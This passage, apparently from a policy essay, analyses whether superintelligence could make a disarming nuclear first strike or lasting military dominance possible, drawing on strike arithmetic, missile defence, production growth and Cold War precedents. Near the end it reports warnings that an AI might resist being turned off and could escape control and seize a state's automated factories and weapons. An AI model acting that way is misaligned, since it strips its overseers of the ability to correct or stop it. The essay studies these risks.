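| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.95% | 95% | 0.05 |

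An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of failing against each of 100 launchers will usually leave at least one intact. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100, its chance of failing against each one must be no higher than about 1 in 2,000.

In practice, the same sensors and software would guide many of the attempts, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the attacker's method has a hidden flaw, such as an inability to recognise a new kind of decoy. If it has the flaw, it destroys only about half the launchers. If it doesn't, it has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The average chance of destroying each launcher is still 99 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 100 is 97 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the attempts were independent.

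This helps the attacker, but it also makes failure much worse. A failed attack usually leaves one or two launchers when failures are independent, but it leaves about 50 with the shared flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 10 per cent, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many missiles the attacker builds and however accurate they are. The calculation therefore depends on the chance of a flaw, which is very hard to estimate before a war for the same reasons that forecasts of a first strike are hard to check.

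A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's warheads would leave about 30. Public estimates in 2025 gave Russia about 4,300 warheads available for military use, of which about 1,700 were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. The same rate of destruction would leave Russia with about 215 warheads, or about 85 if counting only those deployed. The actual number of survivors could be far from the average because each submarine carries many warheads, so an attack that missed one full submarine would leave many more than one that missed a few missile trucks.

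Analysts disagree about how much it would matter if some weapons survived. Many academics believe that if even 10 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons did, the damage would be so terrible that "winning" would mean little. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy calls this a political question, since no technical study can determine how much damage a government would accept.

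The disagreement matters because, under the earlier decision rule, an attacker would accept a lower chance of success if failure were less harmful. Even if an AI could not guarantee a perfect strike, it might make an imperfect one more tempting by reducing the harm from retaliation.

A damaged state might also choose not to retaliate. According to Pimpale, more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, perhaps killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The victim's leaders would still have their cities and would know that firing their last few weapons could mean losing them, so surrender might be the rational choice. But the attacker would be relying on calm judgement from people who had just suffered a nuclear attack, possibly with colleagues dead and communications failing.

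### Missile defence against the survivors

Pimpale thinks a missile shield makes the entire plan possible, because it would only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. A good enough shield could make up for mistakes in every other part of the plan.

Existing missile defences are far from good enough. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States spread them as evenly as possible over China's 30 surviving warheads, about ten warheads would get through on average.

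The table gives the chance that a better shield would stop every warhead, assuming 5 per cent of China's warheads, or of Russia's deployed warheads, survive and the country launches all of them.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | 30 Chinese warheads | 85 Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 1% |
| 99% | 74% | 43% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 92% |

One way to reach these high rates is to build several layers of missile defence. If three layers each stopped 80 per cent of warheads and failed independently, together they would stop 99.2 per cent. But a decoy that fooled one layer might also fool the next, and then more of the victim's retaliatory warheads would get through after a first strike.

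Pimpale proposes cheap interceptors on the ground, lasers to tell warheads from decoys, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. He estimates the orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. He thinks such a system could work well against a few dozen warheads but not against a full arsenal.

At any moment, most of the orbital interceptors are on the wrong side of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could destroy about 60 such missiles fired together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived an attack, which is all Pimpale's argument requires. But a state that kept its surviving missiles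 close together and fired them at once could overwhelm the shield.

Cost estimates for missile defense vary enormously. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might be able to stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not Russia's. If AI cut the cost to a tenth, or $350 billion, the United States could afford it, but the system would be no better at stopping Russian missiles unless it was also much larger or more capable.

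A rival could respond by building more missiles and decoys, or by delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the examples of nuclear-armed underwater drones and small weapons hidden in the enemy's country in advance, and points out that drug smugglers regularly get past border controls. Pimpale is less worried about underwater drones. He notes that Russia's Poseidon torpedo is unproven and can threaten only coasts, and he expects the sensors that find submarines to find it too. Winter-Levy adds that a rival could alter its missile tests to mislead any AI learning from them.

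The shield also conflicts with the plan for a surprise attack. An attacker might conceal a new way of analysing satellite images, but it could not hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival would see them before they were ready and have reason to disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. The first strike would then leave more weapons for the shield to stop. Pimpale answers that the leading state could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next, so the plan depends on how long the lead lasts.

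### How far the answer depends on the victim

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers it unlikely that a first strike to find and destroy weapons would be enough by itself, but says it could plausibly succeed if combined with a shield. It concludes that even this combination would probably fail against China, because China's own AI industry would let it keep improving its forces.

Smaller nuclear powers are much more vulnerable to being disarmed. They have fewer weapons and fewer ways to deliver them, and a modest missile defence could stop a larger share of the weapons that survived a first strike. This is a problem for Fearon's argument, because the arsenal of North Korea, his main example, would be one of the easiest for a future AI to neutralise.

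Russia is harder to disarm because its forces are large and varied. But without an AI industry of its own, it might struggle to keep up with new sensors. Simple countermeasures would help it for a time, though Pimpale thinks additional silos and submarines would eventually cost Russia more to build than they would cost the attacker to defeat.

All these judgements are about technologies people can already describe. A superintelligence might discover a method nobody has thought of, and no list of countermeasures can rule that out. This possibility is a reason to doubt that today's arsenals will always be safe, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike will be possible. The attacker would still have to build the new weapon, use it against every part of the arsenal at about the same time and trust it without a realistic test. On present evidence, AI could greatly reduce the number of weapons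 that survive a first strike on an unprepared state, but it is much less likely to make attacking a large, alert nuclear power worth the risk.

### What a frightened state might automate

A state could become dangerous long before anyone was able to disarm it. Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more risks with AI, and suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon would also fit this pattern.

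This prediction comes from theory, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence to test it because armed forces have only begun to use AI in nuclear systems. He also gives reasons for optimism. Generals want weapons that work and that they control, which should make them wary of unreliable software. An AI that recognised a real missile launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think.

The danger is clearest in early warning. In 1983, a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. An AI doing the same job would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones, and it might fail in a situation that nobody had simulated.

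An officer overseeing an automated system may not catch its mistakes. Horowitz describes an experiment in which people monitored instruments, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer. Those with the computer did worse. They missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Horowitz calls this automation bias and thinks it is most dangerous while a technology is new and people expect too much of it. Later, after some accidents, people may trust the technology too little and ignore a correct warning that an alarm is false.

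Suppose an automatic system for retaliation makes a disarming strike pointless but has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake. Over 25 years, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. A government that felt safe would not accept this, but one that saw a 20 per cent risk of a disarming attack might. Horowitz expects autocratic governments to be more willing to take such risks, because a machine cannot refuse an order or join a coup.

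In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* considers this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definition of human control and no way to enforce it. A stricter agreement would also be hardest to reach with the governments that most need it. As Horowitz points out, a state that fears losing its leaders in a sudden attack may think an automatic response is worth the risk of an accident.

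## Whether a lead would be large enough and last long enough to be decisive

To disarm a rival with AI, a state would first have to turn a lead in software into a lead in weapons. Its AI would speed up research into better AI, and the better AI would design new weapons. Factories would then have to build the weapons, and armed forces would have to learn to use them. A rival could catch up at any of these stages.

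### When AI speeds up AI research

The argument for a runaway lead is that AI could do the work of AI researchers. IAPS notes that chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so the first laboratory to automate its research might make a lot of progress before it ran out of improvements. Suppose automation makes research ten times as fast, and a rival automates six months after the leader. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old speed. The rival can then make the same progress in six months, so the leader is still six months ahead, but each month of its lead represents ten times as much progress as before.

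A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach, because the slowest part of the work limits the overall speed. If AI did 80 per cent of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the laboratory would work only five times as fast. The AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work to reach ten times. Experiments also need chips and time. Having more AI researchers waiting for the result of a three-month training run would not make it finish sooner.

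The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes, or of its projects that AI leads, does not measure how much faster the laboratory is working, because the AI may be doing the parts that were never slow. Rivals may also be using similar tools, in which case everyone speeds up and nobody gains a lead.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the feedback loop in algorithms might lead to superintelligence within months, while other loops could still transform the world but may take five to 20 years. If a military lead depended on the slower loops, rivals would have years to respond.

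### Wonder weapons

Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example was an AI so good at breaking through an enemy's cyberdefences that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, is based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd.

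Software weapons need no factories and cost almost nothing to copy, so a lead of a few months is more likely to matter in cyberwar than anywhere else. But the attack in Mitre's example removes only the victim's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. The victim would still have its nuclear weapons, which are much harder to disable through a computer network. Software weapons can also lose their value quickly, because a victim that discovers how the attack worked can fix the weakness, and a rival can get the weapon by stealing a copy.

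Physical weapons take longer to develop and deploy. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines that AGI produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Someone still has to settle thousands of details about the factories and production processes, and the armed forces face thousands more decisions when the drones arrive. AI could make many of these decisions faster than people and test designs in simulation. But a simulation may leave out whatever makes the real weapon fail, so engineers would still need to build and test prototypes.

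### What factories can build

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories that build more robots. He suggests that economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and that within a decade at most, the economies of the leading states would far exceed those of states that had fallen behind. If two economies started out the same size and one grew at 30 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. He imagines the leading state building millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

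The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, April 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, the report estimates that factories could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without meeting especially hard limits. A billion a year would be difficult, partly because it would take so many propellers. Humanoid robots would take longer to produce in large numbers. The world made about 16,000 in 2025, and the existing supply of precision gearboxes would limit production to about 500,000 a year until suppliers expanded.

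War can make production grow much faster. American fighter plane output grew by 25 per cent a year before mobilisation for the Second World War, and then nearly tripled each year. The United States also built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, but this took four years despite wartime urgency and huge government spending. The war in Ukraine raised growth in American and European artillery shell production from almost zero to about 70 per cent a year.

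Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots building robots, so their figures are better evidence about the first few years than about what a superintelligence could do later. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, discusses an estimate for that later period. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It suggests that if machines supplied all the labour, an economy that reproduced itself could double about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

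Some people expect much faster growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that can reproduce themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. They consider the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits natural resources would impose.

How much a head start matters depends largely on the doubling time. In the table, two states begin with equal industries and grow at the same speed, and the only difference is that one starts six months earlier.

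| Time for output to double | Leader's output compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 33 months (drones, 2022–2025) | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

Shortages of materials and energy would stop weekly doubling long before it reached the table's last figure. But the table shows why people who agree about the size of a lead in AI can disagree completely about its military value. With annual doubling, a six-month head start gives the leader 40 per cent more weapons than its rival, which would help in a conventional war but would hardly make the leader unbeatable.

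The state with the best AI may also not build the fastest. Denain and Rivière find that building a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in Western countries. American companies could cut this to six to ten months by converting existing car plants. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

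### How armed forces learn to use new weapons

Mitre told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Britain introduced tanks in 1916. In 1940, the German army had fewer tanks than the British and French forces it faced, but it concentrated them in divisions with radios and air support, and defeated the Allies in six weeks.

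AI may be no easier to adopt. *Artificial intelligence in war* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that AI's effectiveness depends on how organisations use it as well as how sophisticated it is. The paper is about machines that make predictions from data, and was written before AI could carry out long tasks by itself. More capable systems might take over much of the planning and training, and a robot force could learn a new tactic from a software update. But generals would still have to decide how far to trust AI, and armed services that stood to lose money or influence would have reasons to resist it.

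Fearon thinks these disagreements limit what even AGI can achieve. People in different parts of an organisation want different things and know things that others don't, and no amount of intelligence makes them reveal what they know or agree on what to do. He suggests that the greatest military benefit may go to the country that uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that doing so would depend more on the country's society and government than on its AI.

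In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026), Burdette et al. examine how AI could change the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyberattack and cyberdefence. They suggest that American forces may have to change important parts of how they operate. They recommend using AI to support larger numbers of weapons, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it.

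Several of these would help a trailing state too. Deception and resilience protect a defender, and a state with weaker AI could compensate with numbers. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, a popular account of the RAND report, describes a battle in which, according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War, 950 cheap drones would defeat a force of better ones.

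In Lanchester's square law, a well-known model of combat, the strength of a force is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side with half as many drones would therefore need drones more than four times as good to win. The law assumes that every drone can fire at every enemy drone, which is rarely true. But it suggests that a state would need a very large lead in quality to overcome a rival with more factories.

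### A six-month lead

Suppose the leading state's AI designs a new weapon in month 0, and a rival state gets equally good AI in month 6 and immediately designs the same weapon. The table shows how long the leader has the weapon to itself, depending on how long each state takes to build it.

| Months the leader needs | Months the rival needs | Leader has it | Rival has it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
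| 24 | 24 | Month 24 | Month 30 | Leader alone for 6 months |
| 24 | 9 | Month 24 | Month 15 | Rival first by 9 months |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | Month 2.4 | Month 8.4 | Leader alone for 6 months |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | Month 2.4 | Month 6.9 | Leader alone for 4.5 months |

Slow production does not shorten the leader's monopoly if both states are equally slow, but it gives the rival more warning. In the first row, the rival has two years to notice the new factories, steal the design, or move and hide its missiles. After a tenfold cut in production time, it has ten weeks.

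Faster production also lets the leader do more with its head start. Six months is only a quarter of a two-year production cycle, but if production takes 2.4 months, the leader can finish two generations of weapons and half of a third before its rival has comparable AI. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on this kind of speedup.

If the rival builds faster, as in the second row, it gets the weapon first even though it has worse AI for six months. Cutting both states' production times tenfold restores the leader's advantage, because the difference in their factories then matters less than the difference in their AI.

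Training could remove much of the benefit of faster production. If forces need a year to learn to use the weapon and AI cannot shorten this, the leader's total time falls from 36 months to 14.4, so the whole process is 2.5 times faster instead of ten times faster. The rival would again have more than a year of warning.

A six-month monopoly on a new weapon is decisive only if the leader can win within those six months. In that time, the leader would have to build enough of the weapons, and they would have to overcome the rival's nuclear forces.

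### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also achieve dominance more slowly, without a revolutionary weapon. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The essay presents its conclusions as tentative.

At present, countries tend to grow exponentially. If two of them grow at the same rate, their relative size never changes. Forethought argues that AGI could make growth itself accelerate, because a country could turn its output into more AI and robots, which would be additional workers. In its simplified model, output at time *t* is

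*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to output, so a larger economy grows faster.

For example, suppose two economies of 60 and 40 do not trade or share technology. The larger initially grows at 5 per cent a year and the smaller at 3.3 per cent. After 18 years, the larger has reached 600 and the smaller 100. Less than two years later, the larger has reached 6,000 and the smaller about 118, so the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60 to 98 per cent. The formula goes to infinity in year 20, which no real economy can do, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

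Trade makes the leader's task harder. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and the other countries traded among themselves, those countries would together form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

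No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many countries, so a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. Forethought replies that a country growing fast enough would soon recover, and could use the threat of a break to negotiate favourable terms or reduce its dependence gradually.

Allies might also hesitate to join a leading group, because they could be left behind later. If countries with 51 per cent of world output can leave the other 49 per cent behind, then members with 26 per cent can later do the same to those with the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a group together, and a single country would not have the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

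If the plan worked, the leading state would gain more by waiting than by war. But its growth would be visible for years, and the states falling behind would still have their nuclear weapons. Forethought adds that a dominant country could seize resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes, but it is uncertain whether a modest lead on Earth would secure most of them.

### Copying and theft

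According to Forethought, the strongest objection to its argument is that countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. This is how Japan and China were able to grow faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century.

AI companies have already seen competitors reproduce their advances quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Forethought says that even the announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing time. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, after copying and improving on American training techniques. It also published the model, so others did not have to repeat the work.

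A four-month gap in one kind of model is weak evidence of how long a military lead would last. OpenAI was selling a product and wanted publicity, whereas a secret weapons project would publish no graphs and sell no access, so rivals might take longer to catch up. But a trailing state does not need the best model if a slightly worse one can design nearly the same weapon. Tests of the two countries' models can measure the gap in mathematics or programming, but they don't compare the countries' factories or armies.

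To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling much of what AGI made possible. Those companies would have strong reasons to sell, because AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Forethought imagines German workers following instructions from American AI to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany.

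A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that spying will become much harder once AI does the research. No human employee would know the important secrets, so nobody could leak them or sell them to a foreign government, and the leader's superior AI could defend its networks. The commenter concludes that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and no one attacked it or cut off its trade.

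That might protect the AI, but the products would be harder to protect, because a rival can take apart any robot it manages to buy. The leader might also lose some of its advantage in AI before it could build a similar advantage in industry. If software progress slowed after a year while factories took another decade to expand, trailing states would have time to develop equally good AI.

IAPS notes that even if China stole American models, it might not be competitive because it has less computing power. If the United States had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies of the same AI researcher. But IAPS also thinks a large lead might never develop if a rival could keep stealing models deep into an intelligence explosion.

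Rivals could match gradual improvements with their own projects, so Katzke and Futerman think only a very rapid leap would be decisive. A rival might also take the lead after AGI arrived, because resilience to AI accidents can become an advantage. According to RAND, such resilience would matter most if failures spread through infrastructure and supply chains.

On this evidence, a lead of a few months could be decisive only if AI sped up research, production and training together, and the leader also kept its rival from copying the results. Software weapons don't depend on some of these conditions, but they are also the least able to permanently eliminate a nuclear arsenal.

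### Whether any state would control the advantage

If a state built superintelligence first, the winner could be a leader or small group within it rather than the state as a whole. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power at home as well as abroad. A leader who no longer needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers could ignore courts and elections. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on "AI-enabled coups", in which one person or a small group controls a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Forethought notes that such a group would be more willing than an elected government to give up trade in order to dominate the world.

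The AI might also not obey anyone. Mitre warns that a system whose goals differed from its makers' could resist being turned off, because it couldn't achieve those goals once it was off. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that it is more dangerous if the argument for racing is right. If a superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, one outside human control could defeat those of the state that built it.

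They also argue that the danger would be greatest when a lead is most likely to be decisive. An AI that improved very rapidly would leave little time for rivals to catch up, and just as little for its makers to understand and test it. A state six months ahead that needed eight months to check its system would have to give up its lead or use the system before fully checking it. If research ran at ten times its usual speed, the state would lose ten months' worth of progress at the usual rate by stopping for even one month of testing. Slower progress would give the makers more time to find and correct mistakes, but would also let rivals keep up.

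If the AI escaped, it would gain control of whatever automated factories and weapons the leading state had built to secure its advantage, and it could use them against that state as well as its rivals.

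## What leaders have done with such opportunities, and what they believe about this one

Several states have held a large military lead that they expected to lose, and some of their leaders considered attacking while it lasted. Those who held back lacked the means to win, doubted that an attack would work, feared what they would lose, or thought it wrong. Superintelligence could give leaders the means to win and make them less doubtful that an attack would work, so it matters which of these reasons held earlier leaders back.

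### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some prominent people wanted it to exploit this monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, argued in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

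The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. According to declassified government figures, the United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Crews needed about two days to assemble each one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned bombing of 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The monopoly did not intimidate Stalin much either, since he blockaded West Berlin while only the United States had the bomb.

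American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. *Are you really in a race?*, an EA Forum essay about mistaken arms races, points out that they expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build a bomb. A state has the strongest reason to attack just before it loses such an advantage, but American leaders had no warning that they were about to lose theirs.

The debate grew louder after the Soviet test, because the United States was still far ahead. In August 1950, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned him. A few days later, the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. President Truman then said on the radio that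 preventive war was a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, the policy paper that shaped American strategy from 1950, also raised the practical objections that an attack might not force Moscow to surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

By 1954, the United States had more than 1,500 nuclear weapons and had tested hydrogen bombs, so a lack of means no longer explains why it didn't attack the Soviet Union. In 1953, President Eisenhower had privately wondered whether his duty to future generations might require him to start a war at the most favourable moment. He rejected the idea, and around the end of 1954 his official strategy ruled out preventive war. He objected partly because victory would leave the territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined and without a government. That objection could be weaker for a state with superintelligence, because an army of machines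 might make such a territory easier to control.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union would soon have an opportunity to strike first. It had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before the first successful American test. Several hundred such missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and prevented retaliation. In 1958, the air force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union might have that many by 1959 if it made a crash effort. According to *Are you really in a race?*, a June 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at only four, all at one site, while the United States had about 40.

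Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, concluded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had deliberately forgone a first-strike capability in the only years when he might have been able to get one. Ellsberg saw this as evidence that the Soviet Union was not bent on world conquest. But Khrushchev also had a good practical reason to wait for better missiles, because his first ones needed enormous launch sites and took hours to prepare.

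The new estimate meant that the United States actually had the window of opportunity. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen examined a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces by a small number of bombers. He thought it had a fair chance of destroying most of the weapons that could reach the United States. But Kennedy did not attack. A few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and the Soviet Union had many shorter-range weapons aimed at western Europe.

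This may be the closest precedent for a leading state with superintelligence. The United States had a large but temporary advantage over a rival with few long-range weapons. A machine that could confirm the location of every Soviet weapon would have removed much of the doubt. But it would not have protected Europe unless the attack could also destroy the weapons aimed there.

In October 1961, the American official Roswell Gilpatric revealed in a speech that Washington knew the true nuclear balance. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. Kennedy later put the odds that the crisis would have led to war at between one in three and even. In this case, the weaker side did not submit when it learned that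 it was vulnerable.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack, that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites, and that bombing would only delay the programme. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

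China tested a nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. It used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack on the plant they were watching might have missed the one that made the bomb's fuel. Better intelligence could have corrected that mistake. But American advisers also thought they could live with a Chinese bomb, and leaders who expected a rival to build superintelligence might not accept it as readily.

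The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, after border clashes with China, which by then had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow bombed Chinese nuclear sites. No attack followed, and historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders were serious or only wanted to frighten China into talks.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, destroying it without losing any aircraft. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which Syria did not rebuild.

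For years, Israeli leaders discussed bombing Iran's nuclear sites but held back, partly because Iran's ally Hezbollah could fire thousands of rockets at Israel from Lebanon. In 2024, Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. It attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers dropped 14 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz.

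President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where the uranium was.

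The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated across the region and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In November, Trump was still talking to China's president, Xi Jinping, about their shared interest in keeping energy flowing through the strait and making sure that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

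Israel's decision supports part of the argument for decisive war, because a state that had long wanted to attack did so soon after its likely losses fell. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and even with complete control of the air, the attackers could not be sure what they had destroyed. A state that bombed a rival's data centres would likewise be unsure whether copies of the AI survived elsewhere.

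### Which restraints would remain

| Reason for restraint | A clear example | What superintelligence might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of means | The United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union in 1948 | Remove it, by providing new weapons |
| Doubt | Kaysen could not promise that every Soviet weapon would be destroyed in 1961 | Reduce it, if leaders trusted the forecasts |
| Cost | Israel feared Hezbollah's rockets before 2024 | Reduce it, if defences could stop retaliation |
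| Norms | Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950 | Nothing directly |

Norms are the only restraint that better technology would not affect, but their strength is hard to judge because leaders have usually invoked them when an attack was also dangerous. The best evidence for them may come from the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise air attack on the missiles partly because it would resemble Pearl Harbor. President Kennedy chose a blockade instead, but a blockade also carried less risk of war. Norms did not stop Israel from bombing Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, or Israel and the United States from bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

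The record is also small. Suppose it contains five occasions when one great power might have attacked another's nuclear forces or programme and did not: the United States against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, the mid-1950s and 1961, the United States against China in 1963–64, and the Soviet Union against China in 1969. If the chance of an attack had been 30 per cent each time, there would still have been about a 17 per cent chance of no attack on any of the five occasions. At 45 per cent each time, that chance would have been about 5 per cent. The cases also aren't independent, because they involved the same governments and sometimes the same officials.

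More importantly, none of those leaders had good reason to think an attack was almost certain to work. The decision rule in the earlier example required odds better than 21 to 1, so by that rule they were right to hold back every time. Their restraint is therefore consistent both with leaders never starting such a war and with leaders starting one as soon as the odds are good enough. No president has had to decide whether to believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, a question Nikita Lalwani raises in the interview with 80,000 Hours.

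### When a false belief is enough

A state can also attack because it wrongly thinks a window is closing. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner: weapons nobody can resist, defences that can stop a nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Fear of these could start a war even if none of them is possible. The collection's editors say the same of a disarming first strike, which could provoke a preventive attack even if it were a technical fantasy. In the earlier model of a trailing state, the decision to attack also depended on how likely its leaders thought a collapse in its power was, even if they were wrong.

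Governments have often overestimated their rivals. American scientists built the first atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one, but Germany had decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. According to *Are you really in a race?*, American intelligence in the mid-1950s believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, but in 1956 it had about 30 of the model that most worried the Americans. The United States built more than 2,500 bombers in response. The United States had also destroyed its biological weapons, but in the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed it was cheating on a treaty banning them, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

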